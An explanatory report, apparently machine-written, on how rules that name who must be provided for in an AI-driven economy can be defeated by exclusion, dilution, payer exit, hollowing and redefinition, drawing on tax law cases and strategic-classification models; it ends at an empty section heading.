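# Writing rules that name who an AI-era economy must provide for: lessons from tax anti-avoidance law

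## Rules that name who must be provided for

Many laws name a group of people and require someone to provide for them. A state pension law entitles everyone above a certain age to a monthly payment from public money. A minimum-wage law entitles workers to a certain hourly wage, which their employers must pay. Lawyers have no single term for such rules, so this report uses "beneficiary rule". The beneficiary class is the people the rule entitles to money, services or protection, and the payer is the company, person or state body that must provide the benefit.

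Most working-age adults in rich countries live on their own or a relative's wages, and beneficiary rules mostly cover childhood, sickness, unemployment and old age. If AI systems take over much of paid work, most people may have to depend on these rules for their living. A great deal of money would then depend on the rules' exact wording, and everyone with money at stake would have a reason to look for a loophole, a way to satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. The practical question is which ways of drafting and enforcing beneficiary rules hold up when capable people and AI systems search for loopholes.

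### Why a living may come to depend on legal texts

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, set out the economic mechanism with a small model. Output *Y* comes from physical capital *K* (buildings and machines, including chips and robots) combined with cognitive work, which people (*H*) or AI systems (*AI*) can supply:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

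Production needs both machines and instructions, so whichever grows more slowly becomes scarce and takes a rising share of income. Wages depend on *G*, that is, on how well AI can stand in for people. If AI remains a tool that needs a human user, human thinking stays scarce and labor keeps a stable share of income. The same is true in the long run if AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, though inequality may stay high for a long time first. If AI can do every essential task, the share going to human work tends to zero. The share going to AI software eventually does too, because software can spread to whatever hardware exists, and nearly all income then goes to physical capital.

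Income would then depend on what people own, and ownership is far more concentrated than the ability to work. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has it all). Growiec and his co-authors cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

Governments also depend on wages. The journalist Chris Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024, and 46 percent in the UK. If AI removed people's wages, it would also remove much of the money that governments now use to support people without wages. So a law for that situation has to name a new payer, because raising existing benefits would not be enough.

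None of this is certain. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* raises the objection that some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that the human worker is part of what the customer wants. Demand for these goods could preserve paid human work even if machines can do everything else. Dorrell reports a similar view from the economist Daniel Susskind, who expects people to keep preferring human artists, teachers and psychologists, at least for a while. The political economist Andy Hall, in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026), found little sign of AI in the US employment figures at that date. Hall also cites a survey in which economists forecast unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030 and 2050 even if AI advances rapidly. But unemployment counts only people who are looking for work, and in the same scenario, forecasts of the share of people in the labor force in 2050 ranged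 from roughly 45 to 65 percent.

### Would the transfers last?

Suppose that legislators do pass a generous law. Whether it would survive is a matter of real dispute, and Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, give both views. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the whole range of tasks.)

The pessimistic view is based on history. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps in part because factory owners needed literate workers who lived close together, and such workers could also organize and strike. Once labor is worth comparatively little, strikes are no longer a threat. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that advanced economies built welfare states to stave off revolution, and that an elite whose production and military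 power no longer depended on the size of the population would have an incentive to dismantle them and no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to prepare for.

Other writers raise a similar worry by comparison with rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil. These states become less responsive to citizens when they do not depend on taxing them, and Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), suggest that the same might happen to states run largely by AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that legislators should therefore tax the use of AI models now, before governments lose their reason to do so. But the paper overstates its examples. It says most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, when both states have long spent oil money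 on jobs and subsidies for their citizens. Alaska, another oil economy, pays residents dividends from a public fund. Resource income seems to make it easier for states to neglect their citizens, but it does not seem to make neglect inevitable.

The optimistic view rests on the fact that essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor the market values little, above all the elderly. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature against continuing these transfers indefinitely. In their account, enforcement holds the system together. If one rich person cheats on taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that force the cheat to pay, and the others keep paying because they would face the same treatment.

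The elderly are an imperfect precedent. Most of them used to work, and the workers who now pay for them expect to grow old. A permanent transfer from a few owners of machines to everyone else would have neither support. Trammell and Ho grant that one might want a firmer guarantee than the goodwill of the wealthy, and they rank the proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the capital itself:

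- Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash, and citizens' only hold over the capital is their vote.
- Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and distributes the dividends.
- Under universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares directly.
- At the far end, each citizen could also hold a switch that shuts some of the machines down.

Moving along this list does not remove the need for a beneficiary rule, because somebody still has to specify who gets the shares and whether they may sell them. Growiec and his co-authors note that individuals must not be able to transfer their holdings, or the scheme would stop reducing inequality.

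Hall is skeptical for a different reason, arguing that lasting social contracts come out of conflict. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes and populist rivals, and the British welfare state followed wartime mobilization. The AI companies' own proposals, which include public wealth funds, have no organized public to enforce them. This argument is in tension with the advice to legislate early, because a law passed before anyone has fought for it may have few defenders.

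No wording can protect a law from a legislature that wants to repeal it. But repeal is public and takes votes, whereas a loophole can make a law ineffective while it formally remains in force. Wording probably matters most when a transfer has enough support to survive a repeal vote but too little for legislators to keep closing its loopholes.

### Who pays, who receives, what is owed

Here is an invented sentence of law:

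> A company with more than $1 billion a year in revenue from artificial intelligence shall pay a tenth of that revenue into a public fund, which shall pay every adult resident $1,000 a month.

Like any beneficiary rule, it has three parts that can fail separately. It sets who pays (companies with more than $1 billion in AI revenue, and then the fund), who receives (adult residents) and what is owed (a tenth of the revenue, and $1,000 a month).

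A rule can fail even if nobody tries to avoid it. The amount owed can become outdated. Forecasts of growth in an AI-driven boom go as high as 20 or 30 percent a year. At 20 percent, average income would double in under four years, so a fixed payment of $1,000 a month would then be worth half as much relative to average income, and less than a sixth as much after ten years. Growiec and his co-authors point out that a basic income fixed in money soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy, and they discuss tying it to total output or the capital stock. The definition of the payer can also become outdated. In their model, the share of income going to AI software shrinks toward zero in the long run while the owners of chips and robots collect the gains, so a law that taxed only the software would end up charging the wrong companies.

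Other failures are deliberate, and the law classes them as either evasion or avoidance. Suppose a company has $1.2 billion in AI revenue and owes $120 million. If it hides $300 million of sales from the tax office, that is evasion, which means breaking the law by concealment or false statement. If it instead splits into two companies with $600 million each and files honest accounts for both, it owes nothing. This is avoidance, which means escaping an obligation by arranging one's affairs within the wording of the law. The fund loses $120 million either way, but the remedies differ. Investigators can catch evasion because there is a hidden fact to find. Avoidance can be done openly, so the state gets its money only if the text anticipates the split or gives a court some power to disregard it.

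### Rules and standards

The $1 billion threshold is a bright-line rule, which applies based on facts that the text fixes in advance, such as an age, a date or a sum of money. The drafters could instead have written a purposive standard, under which any company profiting substantially from AI must pay, and a court may decide after the event to disregard any arrangement that defeats the law's purpose.

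*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, is the usual starting point for choosing between rules and standards. It distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterward, for the case at hand. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards tend to take more work to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for the officials and judges who later apply them.

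It follows that the better choice depends on how often the same kind of case comes up. Let *W* be the cost of writing the provision and *A* the cost of applying it once. Over *n* cases the rule is cheaper if

*W*(rule) + *n* × *A*(rule) < *W*(standard) + *n* × *A*(standard)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a precise rule defining "resident" costs $10 million to work out and $5 to apply, while a standard such as "anyone who genuinely makes their life here" costs $1 million to write and $200 to apply. The rule costs $9 million more at the start but saves $195 per case, so it becomes cheaper overall after about 46,000 cases. A payment to every adult in a country would exceed that number immediately. There might be only a few dozen paying companies, each with its own structure, and drafters who tried to foresee every structure would spend much of their effort on cases that never arise. Kaplow's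 reasoning therefore favors a precise rule for who receives and leaves more room for a standard for who pays, possibly in the same law.

Kaplow distinguishes the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. "Aged eighteen or over" is a rule, and so is a forty-page residence test. When legislators patch a rule, amending it to close one loophole at a time, they make it longer but don't turn it into a standard.

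People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, which Kaplow counts in favor of rules. But a company can also use a clear beneficiary rule to work out exactly how to stay on the side of the line where it owes less. The arithmetic above takes the facts of each case as given, so it doesn't account for companies that change those facts, for example by splitting in two.

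### Who does the searching

An optimizer is anyone or anything that searches systematically for the easiest way to satisfy a rule's wording. Payers are the most obvious example. Growiec and his co-authors expect owners of capital to have reasons to move it abroad, misstate its value, or lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own revenue. They add that the price of AI services is probably easier to manipulate than the rent on physical machines, which is a problem for a law that charges companies on their AI revenue.

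People who want to qualify as recipients also look for gaps in the rules. Someone who lives abroad and signs a false declaration of residence commits evasion, while someone who rents a room and sleeps there for exactly the minimum number of nights engages in avoidance and may have a valid claim under the text.

Administrators are easier to overlook. An office that has to save money can cut spending by demanding documents that many residents lack or by answering applications slowly, while every adult resident remains entitled under the rule. If Carvalho's account of elite incentives is even partly right, the pressure to save money would grow as beneficiaries lose political influence.

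AI systems can work for any of these parties, and researchers have begun to test how well they find loopholes. Their main effect may be to lower the price of good advice, so that a single claimant or a local benefits office could afford what a company with $120 million at stake could always buy.

There is no established literature on which beneficiary rules survive this kind of search. The evidence is scattered across fields that seldom cite one another. Tax lawyers have spent decades dealing with payers who rearrange their affairs, and treaty negotiators with companies that pose as members of a favored class. Welfare economists have studied claimants who adjust to an eligibility line, bank regulators have watched lenders restructure around capital requirements, and employment courts have had to decide who counts as a worker when the contract classifies the person as something else. The evidence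 from each field supports conclusions about that field, and applying them to an economy with little paid work is an inference. The inference is weakest on the speed and cost of the search, because nearly all the evidence comes from a time when people who billed by the hour did the searching.

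## Five ways to defeat a beneficiary rule while obeying it

An optimizer who wants to weaken the invented AI law above, with its $1,000 a month for every adult resident, has five main routes:

- Exclusion: the payment office asks for proof of residence that many real residents cannot produce, and stops paying them.
- Dilution: people who live elsewhere, or who already collect a payment under another name, qualify as adult residents.
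- Payer exit: a company reorganizes until it no longer counts as a company with more than $1 billion in AI revenue.
- Hollowing: the fund delivers the $1,000 in a form that is worth much less to the people who get it.
- Redefinition: whoever decides what counts as "revenue from artificial intelligence" decides that less of it does.

These labels are a way of sorting cases, not an established classification, and one case can fit several. The best-documented cases tend to be those that reached a court or a parliamentary inquiry, so some of them went beyond avoidance and were illegal.

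### Exclusion: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2005, the Dutch state paid part of parents' registered childcare costs. The Venice Commission, a Council of Europe panel of constitutional lawyers, describes the scheme in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). The tax office paid nearly every applicant an advance, based on the parent's own estimate for the coming year, and checked the details afterward. Parents had to pay a share of the cost themselves and be able to prove it.

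The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, sets out what counted as proof. The parent, the childminder and the childminding agency all had to sign a contract stating the hourly rate, the hours of care per child per year and the length of the agreement, and all had to sign again if the rate changed. Parents also had to pay their own share when the care took place or shortly after. If one element of the contract was missing, the tax office and the courts treated it as nonexistent, and the parent was entitled to nothing. Article 26 of the governing act then made the parent liable for "the entire amount of the recovery", which in some cases was about €30,000 for each of several years, even though the sum in error was far smaller.

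Nobody profited when Dutch tax officials wrongly found thousands of benefit recipients at fault. In 2013 the public learned that a criminal ring had recruited people to register briefly as Dutch residents and claim housing and healthcare subsidies, and politicians pressed the tax office to be stricter. One anti-fraud team assumed that 80 percent of the recipients it examined were "bad". It stopped payments to whole groups of parents at one childminding agency and found no fraud. Between 2012 and 2019 officials found some 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence, and 94 percent of those findings were unjustified.

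The officials may not have been obeying the law, though they appeared to be at the time. The inquiry's legal appendix traces only part of the "all or nothing" approach to the statute. The duty to prove costs and the liability for the full amount recovered come directly from the statute, but the practice of canceling everything over a minor defect does not. An earlier advisory committee had pointed out that the statute did not require a signature on the contract. The highest administrative court nevertheless backed the approach for years, then reversed itself in October 2019, although the text of Article 26 had not changed. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), the public administration professor Bert Marseille says that the law had never obliged the tax office to demand full repayment.

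Before legislators passed the act, the advisory division of the Council of State objected that it lacked a hardship clause, which would have let officials soften the result in individual cases. The Council for the Judiciary replied, in effect, that such a clause would produce a stream of appeals. Kaplow associates this burden with standards, and the legislators avoided most of it by adopting only a narrow clause about assets. Employers can exclude people in a similar way by labelling them self-employed in a contract.

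By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and officials had recognized 43,753 as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The number of families is probably close to the number of parents, since the scheme pays its basic €30,000 only once per household (Herstel Toeslagen, *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*). DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers also removed over 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

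The number of victims is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. Officials had accepted them because the tax office had supposedly stopped their allowance without writing to them first, but its mailing records showed letters to many of them. If NRC is right, there were at most about 24,000 real victims, and at least €600 million went to the wrong people.

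In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the responsible state secretary, Sandra Palmen, rejects the account as incorrect and incomplete. She writes that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent answered it. Palmen has refused to reopen the files, partly to spare parents further uncertainty. She is also the former chief legal adviser who warned the tax office about the scheme in a 2017 memo. Strict checking also harmed parents in the redress scheme, where a quick first check missed about 14,740 parents whom a fuller review later recognized as victims.

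### Dilution: outsiders who qualify

An office that has just excluded thousands of people has good reason to err in the other direction, and then outsiders get in. If the law fixes the payment per person, as in the Dutch scheme, the payer loses money, but if it fixes the total, the genuine members do. For example, if 250,000 outsiders join a million members, everyone's share of a fixed total falls by a fifth.

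US governments reserve some contracts, or parts of them, for firms owned and controlled by disabled veterans or members of disadvantaged groups. The easiest way for an outsider to qualify is to put an eligible person's name on the ownership papers. From 1993 to 2008 a Pennsylvania manufacturer, Schuylkill Products, won about $136 million of road and transit work through Marikina, a small Connecticut firm whose Filipino-American owner qualified as disadvantaged. Schuylkill's staff did the work, using Marikina's stationery and covering the logos on their trucks with magnetic Marikina signs, and Marikina kept a small fee. In Missouri, prosecutors broke up a "rent-a-vet" scheme in which Zieson Construction, nominally a disabled veteran's company, collected more than $335 million in federal contracts.

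Both schemes were crimes because they depended on false statements, but a company can also benefit lawfully. Under the federal mentor-protégé program, a large firm may form a joint venture with a small one and compete for reserved contracts, provided the small firm does at least 40 percent of the venture's work. Congress intended this, expecting the small firm to learn the trade. If it learns nothing, the arrangement is dilution even though it follows the rules. Companies that set up an office in a country to claim its tax treaty benefits raise the same problem.

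A payment to every person gives people a reason to claim under several identities. During the pandemic, US states paid unemployment benefits quickly and with few checks, and in 2022 the Labor Department's inspector general identified $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments. Some went to people using the Social Security numbers of the dead, and some to people claiming in several states at once. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, after a 2002 paper by John Douceur. His paper showed that a system can't prevent such attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

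Proof-of-personhood schemes try to establish that an account belongs to a human being who has no other account, ideally without revealing who that person is. The company behind World scans people's irises and checks that each pattern is new. Idena, a cryptocurrency network, had everyone solve puzzles at the same time, so that nobody could take the test twice. *Compressed to 0* (Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman, 2024) describes how organizers paid people to pass Idena's test and kept control of their accounts. Each account had a unique human behind it, as the rule required, but the organizers collected the rewards. An iris scan has the same weakness, because it cannot show who controls the account afterward.

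#### Could an AI system be a "person"?

Better AI makes false identities cheaper. A different question is whether an AI system could qualify openly. In US federal statutes the word "person" normally includes companies, so a careless drafter who gave money to "every person" might be giving it to companies too. And the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a company needs no humans in it. The argument runs in four steps:

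1. A human founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC) and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers assets to the company.
4. The founder resigns, leaving a company with property, the power to make contracts and no members.

Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, such as 90 days. Bayern answers that the operating agreement might override this, or that two such companies could own each other. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted that such companies were possible and considered them dangerous, because the usual punishments would not deter them and states compete to offer permissive company law. Matthew Scherer replied in 2019 that Bayern was misreading the statutes and that courts would not accept his reading.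 Scherer is probably right that a judge would reject a memberless company's claim to a welfare payment, but relying on judges to consider a rule's purpose is weaker protection than a text that leaves no room for the claim.

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying personhood to AI, animals and features of the landscape. These laws settle the status of the software but do not seem to address Bayern's case, in which the person is the company that the software runs.

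*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) draws a more useful distinction between fictional persons, such as companies, which exist because the law creates them, and natural persons, who exist anyway and whom the law only recognizes. A payment to "every natural person" therefore excludes all companies, whoever or whatever runs them. It also excludes AI systems for now, because every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats them as objects. The paper predicts that this classification will become harder to maintain as people form attachments to companion robots and want to marry them or leave them money. "Human being" would be safer wording, because if a legislature ever recognized some AI systems as natural persons, every older law that uses "natural person" could expand to cover them without anyone voting on the change.

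A rule that counts AI systems faces a further difficulty. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, consults other companies' models and hires a cluster of small agents that shut down afterward. There is no obvious answer to their question of how many AI actors there were. A levy on each AI worker would have the same problem, because the payer could run one large system instead of a thousand small ones. If the rule instead paid a benefit for each AI system, a claimant could do the opposite.

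Arbel and his co-authors propose an "A-corp", a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans that can act only by using its own digital certificate. They designed it to assign liability for harm, and it would give plaintiffs a definite entity to sue. It would be a poor unit for distributing benefits, since anyone could presumably register more of them.

### Payer exit: the Texas two-step

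When a company's product makes people ill, tort law treats them as a beneficiary class and the company as the payer. Texas law lets a company divide itself into two new ones and choose which gets the assets and which gets the debts. In the "Texas two-step", the company with the debts then files for bankruptcy, which automatically freezes lawsuits against it. Georgia-Pacific was the first to try this, in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Georgia-Pacific Unit’s Claimants Appeal Bankruptcy to High Court* (2026).

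*Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (Niemeyer, 2026), a majority opinion for the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, describes how the building-products company CertainTeed split off its asbestos liabilities. CertainTeed had sold products containing asbestos, was paying about $80 million a year to settle claims, and faced some 60,000 more in 2019. It split into two new companies. DBMP received all the asbestos liabilities, $25 million in cash and a business worth about $150 million, while a new CertainTeed received everything else and promised to cover DBMP's asbestos costs without limit. DBMP then filed for bankruptcy, which froze the claims against it, and the judge extended the freeze to protect the new CertainTeed as well.

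So in principle the claimants can still reach the same money, but they have lost a good deal of time and the ability to take the company before a jury. Michael Herlihy, who used to sharpen saw blades from a CertainTeed pipe plant, learned in 2023 that he had mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. A court refused his request to go ahead with a lawsuit, and the appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026, more than six years after the split.

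The scholars Anthony Casey and Joshua Macey defend the maneuver in a post for the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2022). They argue that without a collective process claimants race to court, and the early winners may leave nothing for people who fall ill later. They think a well-designed split makes the process cheaper without reducing what the company owes. Congress did create a special bankruptcy procedure for asbestos claims in 1994, with a trust to treat present and future victims alike. Robert King, the dissenting judge in Herlihy's case, wrote that the circuit had become a "safe haven" for very wealthy companies (University of Illinois College of Law, 2026). The majority stressed that it was not deciding whether the two-step was legal. The Supreme Court has not decided that question either, and in June 2026 it declined to hear the challenge to Georgia-Pacific's version (Archer,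 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Challenge To 'Texas Two-Step' Ch. 11*).

Johnson & Johnson was less successful in the Third Circuit, where a bankruptcy must serve a valid purpose and the company must be in financial distress. *In re LTL Management LLC* (Ambro, 2024) describes how Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for talc products, which plaintiffs blamed for cancer, into a new company called LTL and backed it with up to about $61.5 billion. The appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy because a company with that much backing was not in distress. Within hours of the dismissal, LTL had agreed to cut the backing to about $30 billion, and it filed again. Its chief legal officer admitted that the cut was meant to address the court's concerns, in other words to put LTL in distress.

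The second case also failed, but only narrowly. The court compared LTL's own worst-case estimate of its liabilities, $21 billion, with the $22.3 billion that a forced sale of the company backing LTL would raise. It left open whether giving up $30 billion of support was bad faith. The test had begun as an inquiry into purpose, but the court was now comparing two numbers, one of which the payer had just changed by contract.

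A third attempt, through a company called Red River, went to a judge in Texas. The Texas Lawbook reports that the judge rejected the bad-faith argument and considered resolving mass tort claims a valid use of bankruptcy. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s Red River Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* explains that the plan failed for other reasons, including irregular voting and the protection it gave to companies that were not bankrupt.

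### Hollowing: charitable payouts that stay put

Sometimes the payer stays in the covered group and pays the full amount, but the money doesn't reach the beneficiaries. A private foundation in the US is a charity usually funded by one family or company. Its donors get a tax deduction when they give, and in return the foundation must distribute roughly 5 percent of its assets every year for charitable purposes.

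A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives up legal ownership of the money but can still advise where it goes. A foundation's grant to such an account normally counts toward the 5 percent of assets it must distribute each year, and federal law sets no deadline for the account to pay anything out. So a foundation with $1 billion can meet its obligation by moving $50 million a year into an account that its own directors advise and leaving it there, even though working charities receive nothing. The Carl Victor Page Memorial Foundation, which the Google co-founder Larry Page funds, met much of its requirement with grants to donor-advised funds in the late 2010s.

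The charities that run these accounts point out that they pay out over 20 percent of their assets a year on average, far more than foundations must, but that average can hide many accounts that pay nothing. Foundations can also have innocent reasons to use one, such as making an anonymous grant. In 2017 the Internal Revenue Service suggested counting foundations' grants to these accounts only if the money moved on within a set time. The Biden administration later proposed a law to do this, but Congress did not pass it.

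### Redefinition: the British pension index

British law requires the government to review many pensions and benefits each year against "the general level of prices", and lets the minister decide how to estimate that level. For decades ministers used the Retail Prices Index. In 2010 the government announced a switch to the Consumer Prices Index, which usually rises more slowly. That September the annual rise was 4.6 percent on the old index and 3.1 percent on the new one, so a public-service pension of £10,000 went up by £310 instead of £460. The gap compounds every year. A government-commissioned review by John Hutton estimated that the change cut the value of public-service pensions by around 15 percent on average. Unions sued, and in 2012 the Court of Appeal ruled for the government.

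The government had a respectable argument, because statisticians had found that the old index overstated inflation. This is probably typical, since people who control a definition can usually find a sound technical reason to change it, and the reason isn't false just because the change saves them money. OpenAI's restructuring raises a similar question about an organization that helps rewrite its own obligations.

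### What a fixed line can block

Private pensions are a useful comparison because their rules differ in wording. The charity Barnardo's wanted its pension scheme to make the same switch. The scheme's rules named the Retail Prices Index "or any replacement" that the trustees adopted, and in 2018 the Supreme Court held that the trustees could not replace an index that was still in publication. The fixed wording blocked the redefinition, but it also kept members' pensions tied to a measure that statisticians no longer trusted. The members benefited in this case, though they could easily have lost out.

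Dilution is also fairly easy to block with a fixed line, provided the line depends on something that is hard to fake. A company cannot be born, so a payment limited to living human beings excludes every company and AI system without anyone having to consider purpose. Ownership papers are much easier to change, so the federal rules on disadvantaged firms add a test of purpose that requires a firm like Marikina to perform a "commercially useful function" and not just pass money along. Fixed lines do little about the Idena problem, where the right person qualifies but someone else gets the money.

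Whether a fixed rule prevents exclusion depends on whom it restrains. Article 26 was a fixed rule, and its rigidity caused much of the harm. A law could instead specify which documents an office may ask for and limit repayment to the amount in error. Some cases would still turn out badly, so an official or a judge needs the power to depart from the rule in those cases.

Payer exit and hollowing are the hardest to block in advance. Legislators can combine the revenue of all companies under common control, which would defeat the simple split in the invented AI law, and they can stop counting grants to donor-advised funds. Each fix deals with one known structure, and a payer with enough money at stake can look for another. Stopping the next one probably requires someone with the power to ask what the arrangement is for. But judges answer that question differently, and payers know it. After two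 dismissals in New Jersey, Johnson & Johnson took its third case to Texas.

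## The mathematics of gaming a published rule

A date of birth is nearly impossible to change, while a lawyer can redraw ownership papers in an afternoon. Computer scientists have tried to quantify this difference in a field called strategic classification, which studies how to sort people correctly when they know the test and can alter what it measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office might count books. Once parents find out, they can buy books that nobody reads, and the count loses its value.

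The model is a game with two moves. First a designer publishes a test that accepts or rejects people. Then each person changes their measured features if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the expense and effort of the change. The designer wants the test to accept everyone whose original features put them in the intended class, and nobody else. Hardt and colleagues assume the test is public because secrets leak and because outsiders can often infer a test from its results. Legislators publish their tests because people are entitled to know the laws they live under.

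### One line and one price

Suppose a law gives a benefit to people who score high enough on a 100-point scale of need, and its drafters mean to cover everyone whose true score is 60 or more. Let *b* be the benefit, *t* the line that the law sets, and *c* the cost of raising one's measured score by a point. Someone whose true score *x* is below the line needs *t* − *x* more points. Buying them pays if

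*c* × (*t* − *x*) ≤ *b*, which means *x* ≥ *t* − *b*/*c*

So anyone within *b*/*c* points of the line will cross it (assuming people who would break even go ahead). With a benefit of $1,000 and a cost of $50 a point, *b*/*c* is 20 points. If the line is at 60, everyone with a true score of 40 or more qualifies. If true scores are spread evenly over the scale, the payer supports 50% more people than the drafters intended.

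Drafters who anticipate this can raise the line to 80. A person at 59 would then have to spend $1,050 to gain $1,000 and has no reason to try, so the program again pays exactly the people it was meant to pay. But a true member at 60 must spend $1,000 to qualify and gains nothing. If scores are evenly spread, members between 60 and 80 spend an average of $500 each, and their total spending equals a quarter of what the program pays out.

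The usual way of scoring such tests doesn't count that loss. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), as in most of this literature, a true member who has to manipulate their features to qualify counts as a correct result. That may suit a bank that only wants to know whom to lend to, but a legislature that wants people to have something to live on should count the money they spend on qualifying.

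Suppose that AI systems prepare the paperwork and the cost falls to $10 a point. Then *b*/*c* is 100 points, the length of the whole scale, so no line excludes anybody.

| Cost per point | Line | Who qualifies | What a true member at 60 spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 60 | 40 and above | nothing |
| $50 | 80 | 60 and above | $1,000 |
| $10 | 60 | everyone | nothing |
| $10 | 80 | everyone | $200 |
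| $10 | 100 | everyone | $400 |

The benefit matters as much as the cost. A claimant who has to raise their score only once to get $1,000 a month for ten years gains $120,000, enough to buy 2,400 points even at the old price of $50 each. Regular retesting helps only if keeping up the false score costs something each time. If people come to live on such payments while AI makes gaming cheaper, the benefit *b* will rise as the cost *c* falls.

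Costs also differ between people. Suppose claimants with a good adviser pay $25 a point and everyone else pays $100. With the line at 80, advised people qualify from 40 upward and unadvised people only from 70, so an advised outsider at 45 gets the money while an unadvised true member at 65 does not. Moving the line shifts both cutoffs by the same amount, so the 30-point gap remains. Equal access to cheap advice would close the gap but also bring more outsiders within reach of the line.

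Some people who change their features really change their situation. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) distinguishes gaming, which leaves a person's true status unchanged, from genuine improvement. Someone who moves to a country with their family to meet a residence test has become a resident, so the drafters have no reason to object.

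### The payer's side of the line

A payer wants to be below the line. The invented AI law charges a company a tenth of its AI revenue once that revenue exceeds $1 billion. Let *R* be the company's AI revenue and *k* the cost of moving one dollar of it outside the legal definition, for instance by selling off a product line. Getting down to the threshold costs *k* × (*R* − $1 billion) and saves 0.1 × *R*. If *k* is more than 10 cents, escape pays for every company with

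*R* < *k* × $1 billion / (*k* − 0.1)

At 20 cents per dollar, every company with less than $2 billion escapes. At 10 cents or less, every company does, whatever its size.

Much of this incentive comes from a jump in the invented law, under which the first dollar over the line costs a company $100 million. Real firms and claimants do cluster on the favorable side of such jumps. If the law applied the charge only to revenue above $1 billion, escape would save a company 0.1 × (*R* − $1 billion) and would be worthwhile only if *k* were below 10 cents, so no company would do it at 20 cents. The fund would collect less, though, since a company with $1.2 billion in revenue would owe $20 million instead of $120 million.

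Removing the jump does little to stop companies from splitting up. A company with $12 billion in AI revenue can become twelve companies with $1 billion each, and all twelve owe nothing with or without the jump. The split saves money unless each of the eleven new companies costs about $100 million or more. If the law counts companies under common control as one, the split saves money only if disguising that control costs less than the tax avoided.

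### How hard is it to find the best rule?

Hardt and colleagues show that the designer's problem is manageable if the cost of a move is the difference in price between where a person starts and ends up. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. No rule then does better than ranking people by how expensive their position is to reach and picking one cutoff. An algorithm can find a good cutoff from a sample of people whose true status is known. On spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, this method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimates were wrong.

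When the costs of gaming a test can follow any pattern, even finding a test close to the best one is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a test that no small change would improve. These are worst-case results, and a law with three or four criteria may never run into them. Corporate restructuring looks more like the hard case, because a company can often reach the same legal position by several routes with very different costs.

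Other recent work relaxes the model's assumptions. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, let current decisions change future manipulation costs, and find that a designer who plans for this curbs gaming better over time. Tax planning probably works this way, since the first client pays for inventing a structure and later clients copy it. In *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025), the designer may leave a case undecided, and tends to do so more often when people are strategic. A benefits office that did this would send doubtful claims to an official or ask for more documents, and some of the delay would fall on honest claimants. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) says the field has neglected audit risk, though that risk probably deters evasion much more than avoidance.

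*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions the assumption that people calculate their best response exactly and proposes a more realistic model of behavior. AI advice might make the original assumption more accurate by doing the calculation for people who would otherwise guess.

### A field experiment in Kenya

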